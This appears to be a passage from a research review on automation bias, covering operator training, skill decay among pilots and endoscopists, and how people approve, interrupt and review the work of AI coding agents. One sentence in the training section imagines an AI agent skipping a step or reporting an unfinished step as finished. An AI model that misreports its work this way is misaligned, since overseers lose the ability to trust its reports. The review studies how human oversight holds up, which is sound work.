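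Among the drivers who had seen only perfect performance, eight came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two hit the barrier. In the other group, four came that close and one of them hit it. The second group also reacted faster and reported less trust in the system. They don't seem to have learned to wait for a warning, even though every earlier problem had come with one. The result agrees with the AutoCAMS finding, although Nkusi and colleagues ran the two groups as separate studies several months apart and did not randomly assign people to them.

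The share of time these drivers spent looking away from the road did not increase with repeated use, staying at about 20% in both groups. Individual glances away seemed to get longer, but Nkusi and colleagues did not test this statistically. The simulated car warned drivers who looked away for more than five seconds, and these warnings may have prevented a larger change.

All of these studies are short compared with how long people keep a car. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a project using data on more than 230 drivers, some of them observed for up to 18 months. That should give a better idea of whether the changes in the first month continue, level off or reverse.

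### Approving and interrupting AI agents

People who supervise AI agents also change their habits with use. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned off all these approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, from 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) among new users to about 9% among experienced users.

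Anthropic thinks that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the agent and intervene when necessary. This is plausible, and would be a sensible way to supervise an agent whose individual steps are mostly harmless. But Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months may also have been unusual from the start. More interruptions don't necessarily mean that users catch more dangerous errors. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

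Users who keep the approval prompts may not read them carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), these users approve 97% of prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the actions were probably safe. In a more informative test, 1,053 paid testers each saw a prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a programming session, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

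The first feedback loop predicts this decline, as the testers had approved many ordinary requests before the dangerous one. The AutoCAMS participants, whose checking did not decline, had explicit instructions to check and received only about five diagnoses in half an hour. However, the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose from a bad command. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked through fastest. Anthropic published the result to support replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review requests badly.

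*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 code changes submitted by AI agents to open-source projects. These reviewers approved 30.1% of the changes in the first half of their review period and 36.8% in the second. Between the first and last tenths of their experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people declined over the same months in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

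Yu and colleagues think reviewers were probably inspecting the code less carefully. The fall in comments is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because reviewers also comment less when they find nothing wrong. If the agents' code improved during those months, more approvals and fewer comments would both be reasonable. The study did not measure code quality directly, so it can't show whether more errors got through.

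*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that people who check an agent's code carefully do not always check its actions as carefully. Of the developers who read through most or all of the code with care, 61% frequently let one or more kinds of action go ahead without examining them closely. Respondents stepped in mostly to correct a misunderstood task and less often to stop a risky action. Developers can review code later, but a command that deletes a database takes effect as soon as someone approves it. An employer who wants to know how well staff supervise an agent should therefore test their approvals separately from their code reviews.

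## Which kinds of training help operators catch the system's errors?

Operators who see a system fail during training later catch more of its errors, but mainly errors of the kind they saw. Explaining automation bias to people has also reduced commission errors, but ordering them to check the system has not. These results qualify Parasuraman and Manzey's well-known conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is true if "prevented" means eliminated, which is probably what they meant, since Manzey had already worked on two experiments in which training helped.

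### Seeing the aid fail in training

Both experiments took place in Berlin, had 24 participants and used AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system. In each, one group only heard that the decision aid could fail, while the other also saw it fail during training. The comparison therefore measures the added effect of seeing a failure.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) summarises the earlier experiment, in which the aid gave some trainees false diagnoses. Those trainees later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the group that had only been warned. But they looked at the instruments no more often than that group when the aid showed no fault. Apparently, seeing the aid misdiagnose faults did not make them suspect that it might also miss some.

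Bahner and colleagues then studied missed alarms. Engineering students first spent a session learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day, they practised with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. The aid handled all ten correctly for one group, but for the other it raised no alarm for two of them. The second group had to record every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute block how well they had done, to make sure they knew about the missed alarms.

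Everyone then worked for 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Saw missed alarms in training | Only heard a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid showed no fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Omission errors at the first missed alarm | 18.2% | 80% |
| Omission errors at the second missed alarm | 18.2% | 22.2% |

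The researchers excluded one student who ignored the instructions, which left 23. The percentages for the first missed alarm probably represent 2 of 11 people in the trained group and 8 of 10 in the other. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 2% to 52% for the first group and from 44% to 97% for the second. The training very probably helped, but the experiment was too small to show by how much.

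The difference disappeared at the second missed alarm because the other group had improved. By then, those students had also seen the aid miss a fault, and this one experience helped them about as much as the training had helped the trained group. It is still much better for operators to get this experience in a simulator, because in a chemical plant the first missed alarm could be the one that leads to an explosion.

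The trained students opened about a third more readings in quiet periods, which is probably how they noticed the fault. Bahner and colleagues did not measure whether this extra checking took time from other tasks, or how often people intervened when nothing was wrong.

### Protection against one kind of failure

The training did not protect students against the false diagnosis. About 74% of participants followed it, with almost no difference between the two groups. The trained students had learned to look for faults that the aid might miss, but they checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings, compared with over 90% in the later AutoCAMS experiments. This limited checking may be why the false diagnosis misled so many of them.

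Students who caught the false diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But about a fifth of those who followed it had opened every reading they needed to reject it, so a more complete check would not have helped them. People who made omission errors were no more likely than others to make the commission error, which suggests the two are separate habits.

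Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover every function of the system and the ways each can fail. For the reactor's decision aid, an instructor would need to stage at least three failures: a fault with no alarm, a false diagnosis of a stuck valve, and a correct diagnosis with a harmful repair. Operators of an AI agent would need to practice with more kinds of failure, because the agent may also skip a step or report an unfinished one as finished.

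It is partly good that the effect is so specific, because calibrated reliance requires operators to distinguish between parts of the system, for example by doubting the aid's diagnoses while still trusting its reliable alarms. The danger is that a plant will stage only the failure that is easiest to simulate and assume its operators are ready for the others.

It is less clear how far the protection extends to other errors within the same function. The Berlin experiments compared alarms with diagnoses, so they do not show whether an operator who has seen the aid mistake a drifted sensor for a stuck valve would be better prepared for it to misdiagnose a pump. The simulator study by Nkusi and colleagues gives some reason for optimism, since experiencing failures that came with a warning seemed to help drivers cope with one that came without.

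Staged failures can also mislead operators about how often the aid is wrong. In the Berlin training, the aid missed two of ten faults. If operators believe that an aid is wrong 20% of the time, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best threshold, β, is 4, so they should override the aid when the evidence is at least four times as likely to appear with wrong advice as with correct advice. For an aid that is wrong 1% of the time, β is 99. Instructors should therefore tell operators how much rarer failures will be at work.

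### Warnings, orders and explanations

Telling people about errors is easier than staging them, and its effect depends on what they are told. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students worked in a simple flight simulation, alone or in crews of two. The study also appeared in a journal as *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000). An automated aid announced events, such as a gauge moving into the red, and told the students which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students could check the aid against gauges and a map, which they knew were always accurate.

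All participants were told that the aid was reliable but not perfect. One group was also told that they could check its instructions, and a second group was told that they had to. A third group was told that they had to check and was also given an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

| What the group heard | Average commission errors, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 |
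| You must check | 3.31 |
| You must check, with an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 |

The explanation reduced commission errors by about a third compared with telling participants only that they could check. The order alone had no detectable effect, nor did adding a second crew member or showing half of the participants the word "Verify" beside every instruction. None of these measures changed the number of omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of 6.

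Skitka reports that the explanation also worked significantly better than the order alone, but this result is less certain. If each of the three groups contained about 32 individuals or crews, the difference of 0.72 errors is only about one and a half standard errors, given how much the scores varied. The difference between the explanation group and the first group is about three standard errors, so that result is much more certain.

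The students who heard the explanation resisted 57% of wrong instructions, compared with 36% in the first group. However, the analysis covered only omission and commission errors, so these students might also have rejected more correct instructions. If an aid is wrong 5% of the time, and rejecting a correct instruction is as bad as following a wrong one, rejecting 1.1 percentage points more of the correct instructions would cancel the gain.

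Another experiment in Skitka's report suggests why a simple warning may have little effect. Students using a similar aid estimated that about 82% of its instructions were right, when 94% were, yet they still followed an average of 3.92 out of six wrong instructions. They already overestimated how often the aid was wrong, so they would have learned nothing new from a warning that it made mistakes.

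A warning can also make people check more without clearly improving their decisions. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as recruiters. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard of ratings supposedly produced by AI. The dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, and participants could discover this only by opening the pages behind the main screen.

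One group got basic instructions. A second group also learned how the AI produced its ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that checking was essential. A third learned that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to justify it.

In the first task, the group with the warning opened an average of 15.2 of the most detailed applicant pages, compared with 8.3 for the group with basic instructions. But the warned group did not choose significantly more suitable applicants. They averaged 4.39 out of 5, against 4.10 in the first task and 4.46 in the second. Reminding people of their responsibility changed neither their checking nor their choices, although Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier flight simulations in which making people responsible for their accuracy reduced automation bias.

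The extra checking may still have been useful. People who opened more pages chose better, and judging by the strength of this relationship, seven extra pages would raise the score by about a quarter of a suitable applicant. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to detect a gain that small reliably, and the group with basic instructions was already close to full marks.

More worryingly, people who had received the warning rated their own decisions higher, at 4.3 on a five-point scale compared with 3.7. An employer who evaluated such a course by asking staff to rate their decisions could easily conclude that it had worked.

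### Teaching how the system works

The recruiters who were warned also learned how the AI extracted information from applications and compared it with the job requirements. Kupfer and colleagues gave the lesson and the warning together, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

Knowing how the plant works is not enough to catch the aid's errors. In the later AutoCAMS experiments, many people who could diagnose the faults by hand still followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Knowing how the aid works may be more useful, provided operators learn where to expect its errors. For example, an operator who knows that the reactor's aid does not use the cooling-water flow has a specific reason to check that reading before opening the bypass.

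Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations shown beside each piece of advice may make a system more acceptable but often fail to make decisions more accurate. Both very technical and very simple explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Romeo and Conti found more promise in getting people to put effort into checking.

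A classroom lesson could have the same drawback as an on-screen explanation, because operators who feel they understand the aid may decide they no longer need to check it. A lesson on how the aid works should therefore end with an exercise in which operators use that knowledge to find an error.

Instructors can also teach rules for situations nobody has foreseen. Sauer et al. describe heuristic rules as short, precise instructions that help an operator think of actions and evaluate them when established procedures don't apply. At the reactor, such a rule might be to find a second reading that should have changed along with the first. This would be useful with any aid, because the operator doesn't need to know in advance how the aid will fail. It might also help people who open all the readings but don't notice that they conflict, though that would need testing.

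### Judging before seeing the advice

An employer can require operators to record their own diagnosis before the aid displays one. This gives them something to compare with the advice, but they may still abandon a correct answer. Some medical students who ranked their diagnoses before consulting a chatbot ended with a less accurate answer than they started with.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a stricter version, in which some participants worked through smaller sub-questions without seeing the AI's answers. Others saw its top two answers. The analysis covers 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. The AI got 46 of them right and 76 wrong.

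When the AI was right, people who saw its answers scored 25.1 percentage points higher than those who worked on the sub-questions. When it was wrong, the two groups did not differ significantly, even though those who saw its answers adopted them more than half the time. Hiding the answers therefore lost much of the benefit of good advice without clearly improving scores when the AI was wrong, though some of the difference may come from the two groups doing different work.

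Operators who judge first and then see the advice can still benefit from it, so this drawback should be smaller for them. But they need time to form a judgement, which they may not have when a reactor is heating up. A plant could require operators to judge first in training and during routine faults, and show them the aid's diagnosis immediately in an emergency. The habit of forming an independent view might carry over to emergencies, but this would need to be tested.

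### Feedback on reliance

Feedback on reliance would tell operators how often they had followed wrong advice and how often they had rejected correct advice. The Berlin students who saw missed alarms received some of this feedback, because the experimenter told them how well they had detected the faults. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the feedback. An experiment that staged the same failures for everyone but gave feedback to only half would separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of seeing the failures.

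Asking people to think about their trust seems to be a poor substitute for feedback on their decisions. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) compared people who had to report their trust in an AI assistant with people who did not, and concluded that performance was largely the same. Over-reliance was 34.8% among those who reported their trust and 37.2% among those who did not, and under-reliance was 40.7% and 42.0%, respectively. Reporting their trust gave people no information about whether it was justified, whereas feedback on their decisions would.

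The feedback should cover both the system errors that operators miss and the correct advice they reject, so that they can't improve their record by rejecting more advice. A monthly report might show that an operator caught seven of ten planted errors and overrode four of 200 correct diagnoses.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Experiment | Size | Followed for | Effect on errors | Effect on accepting correct advice |
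|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing missed alarms in a simulator | Bahner and colleagues | 23 people | 100 minutes | Fewer omission errors at the first missed alarm; commission errors unchanged | Not measured |
| Explaining automation bias | Skitka | 144 people | One session | About a third fewer commission errors; omission errors unchanged | Not measured |
| Warning about errors and explaining the AI | Kupfer and colleagues | 93 people | Up to 20 minutes | More checking; no clear change in decisions | No clear change in overall decisions |
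| Answering without seeing the AI's answers | *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | 122 questions | During the task only | No clear difference when the AI was wrong | 25.1 points less accurate when the AI was right |

Staged failures and an explanation of automation bias have the best results, and there is no reason not to use both. The explanation takes little time and reduced commission errors, while staging failures in a simulator can also prepare people for missed alarms. Neither experiment measured how much correct advice people rejected, so neither shows that the training improved decisions overall.

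The durations in the table are also very short compared with a career. An operator may have to recognise a missed alarm a year after the course, after thousands of correct ones. A plant should therefore repeat the test after several months, using failures the operators do not expect.

Most plants would find it hard to evaluate a course on their own. Suppose training reduces the share of operators who follow a wrong diagnosis from 20% to 5%, the rates Manzey and colleagues found among people who had not seen an earlier failure and people who had. If each operator were tested with one deliberate error, an experiment would need about 75 operators in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Several plants that use the same aid could pool their results. A single plant could also test each operator with several errors over a year, although each error that operators discover will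 train them for the next.

### What survives of the 2010 conclusion

Parasuraman and Manzey were right that training does not prevent automation bias. Even after an explanation of the bias, the students in Skitka's experiment followed more than two out of six wrong instructions from the system. Parasuraman and Manzey's point about instructions also holds up fairly well, since orders and prompts to check had no measurable effect. But an explanation of automation bias is arguably also an instruction, and it did reduce commission errors.

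The 2010 review also concluded that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, and the Berlin results are consistent with this. An hour of practice with a faultless aid left most of the students unprepared for its first missed alarm, but those whose practice included failures did much better. The content of the practice matters more than its length, and extra hours with an aid that never fails may only make operators more confident in it.

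Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks to do at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. This suggests another limit on training, because operators who have learned to look for missed alarms still need time to do so. A plant that trains its operators to check the aid and then gives them a second reactor to watch may lose much of the training's benefit.

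## Does working with automation erode the skills needed to supervise it?

Operators probably lose some of the skills that automation takes over, but the loss varies by skill, and the evidence from AI systems is still limited. In a flight simulator, airline pilots who were used to automation could still fly by hand reasonably well. But when they had to navigate without the computer that normally does it, only 1 of 16 avoided a significant error. After clinics in Poland introduced AI, their doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of the examinations they did without it. A later Norwegian trial found no significant change after doctors stopped using AI.

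### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why automating a plant can make its operators' job harder. Designers automate the tasks they can specify, which are mostly routine, and leave the rest to the operators, including taking over when something unusual happens. Taking over well requires skills that operators used to maintain through the routine work that is now automated. And because the process is already behaving abnormally when they take over, they need more skill than usual despite having had less practice.

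An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a novice overcorrects and makes it swing around the target. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may perform like the novice. At the overheating reactor, such an operator might open the bypass too far, then close it too far, and be unable to tell whether the fault or these corrections are making the temperature swing. Knowledge also fades, because people most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

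The argument that automation erodes operators' skills covers three effects. The first is skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. The second is that newcomers who have only monitored may never acquire the ability. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The third is that operators can keep a skill but lose track of what the process is doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the plant. An operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time, and more practice at controlling the plant would only partly make up for it.

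### Airline pilots without their automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and directs it along a stored route. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and counted errors that would matter in a real flight, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

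The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. Only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to move the controls, turned off. When the whole group flew the arrival that way, they missed 7 of 48 speed assignments and 5 of 48 altitude assignments. With the autopilot on, they missed 4 speed assignments and 1 altitude assignment. The difference was not statistically significant.

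The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. The table shows how many made a significant error when they navigated by radio beacons and paper charts instead of the computer.

| Task | Pilots who made an error |
|---|---|
| Flying to a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 |
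| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the right heading after abandoning the approach | 6 of 16 |

The researchers also disabled the warnings that normally identify a faulty instrument. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong when an altimeter lagged, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their altitude. In another test, a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong, as happened before the crash of Air France flight 447. Fifteen pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

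These results can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them before their years of automated flying. Navigation and fault diagnosis may simply be harder than hand-flying. But Casner and colleagues also describe a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots' control skills had held up well, but cognitive skills such as recalling procedures had deteriorated significantly. Skill decay is therefore probably at least part of the explanation.

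Some pilots may also have lost track of the flight. Nearly all the pilots could still tune and follow a beacon. The serious errors occurred when they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% when it wasn't. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had fallen out of the habit of following the flight when the computer was on, but the study had only 16 pilots, so this is uncertain.

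Fine control of the aircraft seems to depend on recent practice. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues had 57 pilots land by hand after a staged autopilot failure. The 27 long-haul captains had made an average of 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, compared with 16.6 for the 30 short-haul first officers. Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) strayed further from the approach path than licensing standards allow. However, the captains were 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft.

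In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected pilots in four equal groups, captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets, to separate the effects of rank and type of flying. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately, and fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy. Recent practice predicted accuracy significantly better than total flight experience or time since flight school. This is good evidence that practice matters but weaker evidence about automation. Short-haul pilots use autopilots too, and long-haul pilots get less practice partly because they make fewer landings.

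These findings are compatible with those of Casner and colleagues, who counted only large deviations, because a pilot's control can become less precise without becoming dangerous. Still, Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, tested 30 airline pilots on basic manoeuvres without automation and found that they performed below the standard for an airline transport pilot. Pilots may not notice such a decline. Haslbeck and colleagues cite a 2008 study, also by Gillen, in which pilots rated their manual skills higher than their simulator performance justified.

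### Endoscopists on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The system then turned on and off automatically, so it was active only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

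The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the rate had stayed the same, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

The study had no comparison clinics that went without AI, so something else that changed that winter could explain the drop. The later patients were more often men, who have more adenomas, but they were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, so the earlier and later groups may have differed in other ways. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, although these were too rare for a reliable comparison.

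Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of almost 28 years of experience, and three months is a short time for their skills to fade. They may have searched less carefully because they had become used to waiting for a marker. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest that doctors with a reliable aid practise detection less and turn their attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

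*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
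|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly, but the result for the experienced Norwegian doctors is compatible with a drop nearly as large as the one in Poland. The 95% confidence interval for the change in their odds of detection runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, and a 24% fall would lower their detection rate by five points, to about 23%. They also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it much.

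The timing also differed, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear after AI is removed, which would fit a change in attention better than a loss of skill. Ordinary learning during the trial could have hidden a loss of skill among the inexperienced doctors. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in unaided detection.

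Skill erosion would also affect how we interpret trials of AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If using AI makes doctors worse at unaided examinations, and doctors in a trial examine patients both with and without it, part of that gain may come from a lower detection rate in the comparison group.

### Learning with AI from the start

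People who learn a task with AI may never develop the skill to do it unaided. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on people learning a programming library, a collection of ready-made code. AI assistance could affect what people learned, and the effect varied with how they used it. The experiments covered learning a new tool, so they don't show how well someone will catch errors after years of assisted work. They still give employers a reason to test trainees without AI, since a trainee can produce better work with it while learning less.

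AI can also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors in Kraków who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations after training, the AI-trained doctors had an average adenoma detection rate of 35.5%, compared with 30.3% for the others, and took about a minute longer to inspect the bowel. Orzeszko and colleagues think frequent alerts during training taught these doctors to look more thoroughly.

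This comparison is much weaker than one would expect from its 6,000 patients, because it is between two groups of three doctors. Doctors vary widely, and in the Norwegian trial the experienced doctors' rates before AI ranged from 11.6% to 37.3%. One unusually careful doctor in the AI-trained group could account for much of the difference. The Norwegian trial also gives little support for a lasting benefit. Its inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors, their unaided rate was almost the same as before.

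The effect on learning probably depends on whether trainees make their own judgment before seeing the AI's. A trainee who searches the image first gets useful feedback when the AI marks a missed polyp, while one who waits for the marker practices responding to markers rather than finding polyps. The same would apply to a control-room trainee who reads the aid's diagnosis before looking at the instruments.

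The results for experienced pilots may not apply to new ones. Casner and colleagues studied 16 pilots who had all practised hand-flying extensively in their initial training. They warn that their findings may no longer hold if future pilots get less of this practice.

### Practice, recency rules and tests

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift or, if that was impractical, giving them simulator practice. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, Bainbridge recommended that training for extreme situations teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

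Some regulators set minimum amounts of recent practice. Gan and Gan describe two American rules:

- An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.
- A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also take an annual operating test and practise specified abnormal events.

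The flying studies support the idea behind these rules, but they don't show that the minimums are high enough. The long-haul captains studied by Haslbeck and colleagues averaged 3.4 landings in 30 days, or about ten in 90 days, which is over three times the American minimum. Yet a quarter of them exceeded the licensing limits in the simulator. A landing rule also does little to maintain navigation and fault diagnosis, the skills that were weakest in the 747 study. The reactor rules are better in this respect because they combine time on shift with abnormal events and a test.

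Regulators need to measure manual practice as well as encourage it. According to Gan and Gan, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to give pilots more manual flying. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew manually.

The kind of practice matters as well. In the 747 study, pilots whose airline training included puzzling instrument readings handled the instrument failures no better than other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may have covered only a few familiar failures. They recommend more practice at navigation and diagnosis, possibly on computer-based simulators, or having pilots follow the automation more actively. But they doubt whether people can keep their attention on a system that seldom fails.

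For hospitals, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and measuring performance separately with and without it. Measuring both is sensible, but the Polish study gives some reason to doubt that working without AI is enough. After the system arrived, the clinics did 648 examinations without it and 734 with it, so the doctors worked unaided almost half the time, and their detection rate still fell. Ordinary unaided work may not help much because doctors seldom find out about polyps they missed. Practice on recorded examinations with known polyps would provide that feedback, though its effect on skill needs testing. Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now."

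### How much skill is worth keeping?

Gan and Gan propose that organisations decide how much checking ability to maintain by asking what would happen if an automated checker failed. They call people's ability to detect a specified kind of error without the checker "verification capacity". In their view, an organisation should choose which errors its staff must catch, establish what evidence staff would still have, and make sure they could keep catching those errors until help arrived.

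New training can't help immediately, so staff need some ability in reserve. Let K* be the ability required, q the share of ability that survives each period, and L the number of periods before new training takes effect. If no other help is due, the ability at the start, K, must satisfy:

K ≥ K* / qᴸ⁻¹

If staff lose 10% of their ability each month and training takes four months to work, they must start with about 1.37 times the required ability (1/0.9³).

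Gan and Gan measure ability by squaring d′, the measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory, and subtracting a baseline of 0.25 for people without specialist training. Staff who must catch 90% of errors while wrongly rejecting 5% of correct outputs need a d′ of 2.93. With the 10% monthly loss, they would need a d′ of about 3.41 when the checker failed, which is enough to catch about 96% of errors at the same rate of wrong rejections.

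Organisations may not choose to keep such a reserve. Gan and Gan simulated organisations that minimise the combined cost of errors, practice and training. In their simulation, human skill adds less while a better checker is working, so the organisation pays for less practice.

| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% |
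| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% |

These figures come from a model with invented settings, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't predict its size. The organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors in the long run, 8.8% compared with 15.0% for the one with the worst. Cutting practice can therefore be reasonable if only the average matters, but it is much harder to defend if one missed error during an outage could destroy a plant. In the model, keeping enough ability to catch at least half of the errors during any outage raises costs by about 15% for the organisation with the best checker.

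Testing this ability takes many cases. In Gan and Gan's example, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25 with 100 errors and 100 correct outputs. A test of that size can show that a team is far below the required level, but it can't detect one month's decline. An employer would need to pool results from several people or test them over longer intervals.

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a stricter standard, under which AI that improves joint performance should not reduce people's unaided ability. They would track that ability through periodic tests with the AI off. So far they have tried their measures only in a simulation. This standard would be too strict if applied to every skill, because it would require people to maintain abilities they no longer need.

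Van de Sande and colleagues argue that moving human effort to other tasks is not inherently harmful, and compare AI with calculators and autopilots. They say it becomes unsafe when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if the automation is absent, degraded or misleading. Gan and Gan agree that staff may need to keep little or none of this ability in reserve if the organisation has another good checker, can safely delay the work, or can get expert help in time. The organisation could also accept more false alarms during an outage. In their model, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases the share of errors that the least practised staff catch from 21.5% to 50.6%.

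This argument is convincing for outages that everyone notices. If a colonoscopy system goes blank, a clinic can usually postpone a routine examination. But if the system is running and fails to mark a polyp, the doctor has no reason to postpone, and the patient depends on the doctor's own ability to spot the polyp. High reliability makes such misses rarer but no easier to catch. Employers should therefore be more willing to let workers lose skills needed only during an outage than skills needed to notice the system's errors.

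The 747 pilots had stopped practising navigation by radio beacon. An airline could reasonably let that skill lapse if its aircraft carried another independent means of navigation. But its pilots would still need to know where they are and what should happen next, or they couldn't tell that the computer was taking them the wrong way.

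## What do accidents reveal about operator training?

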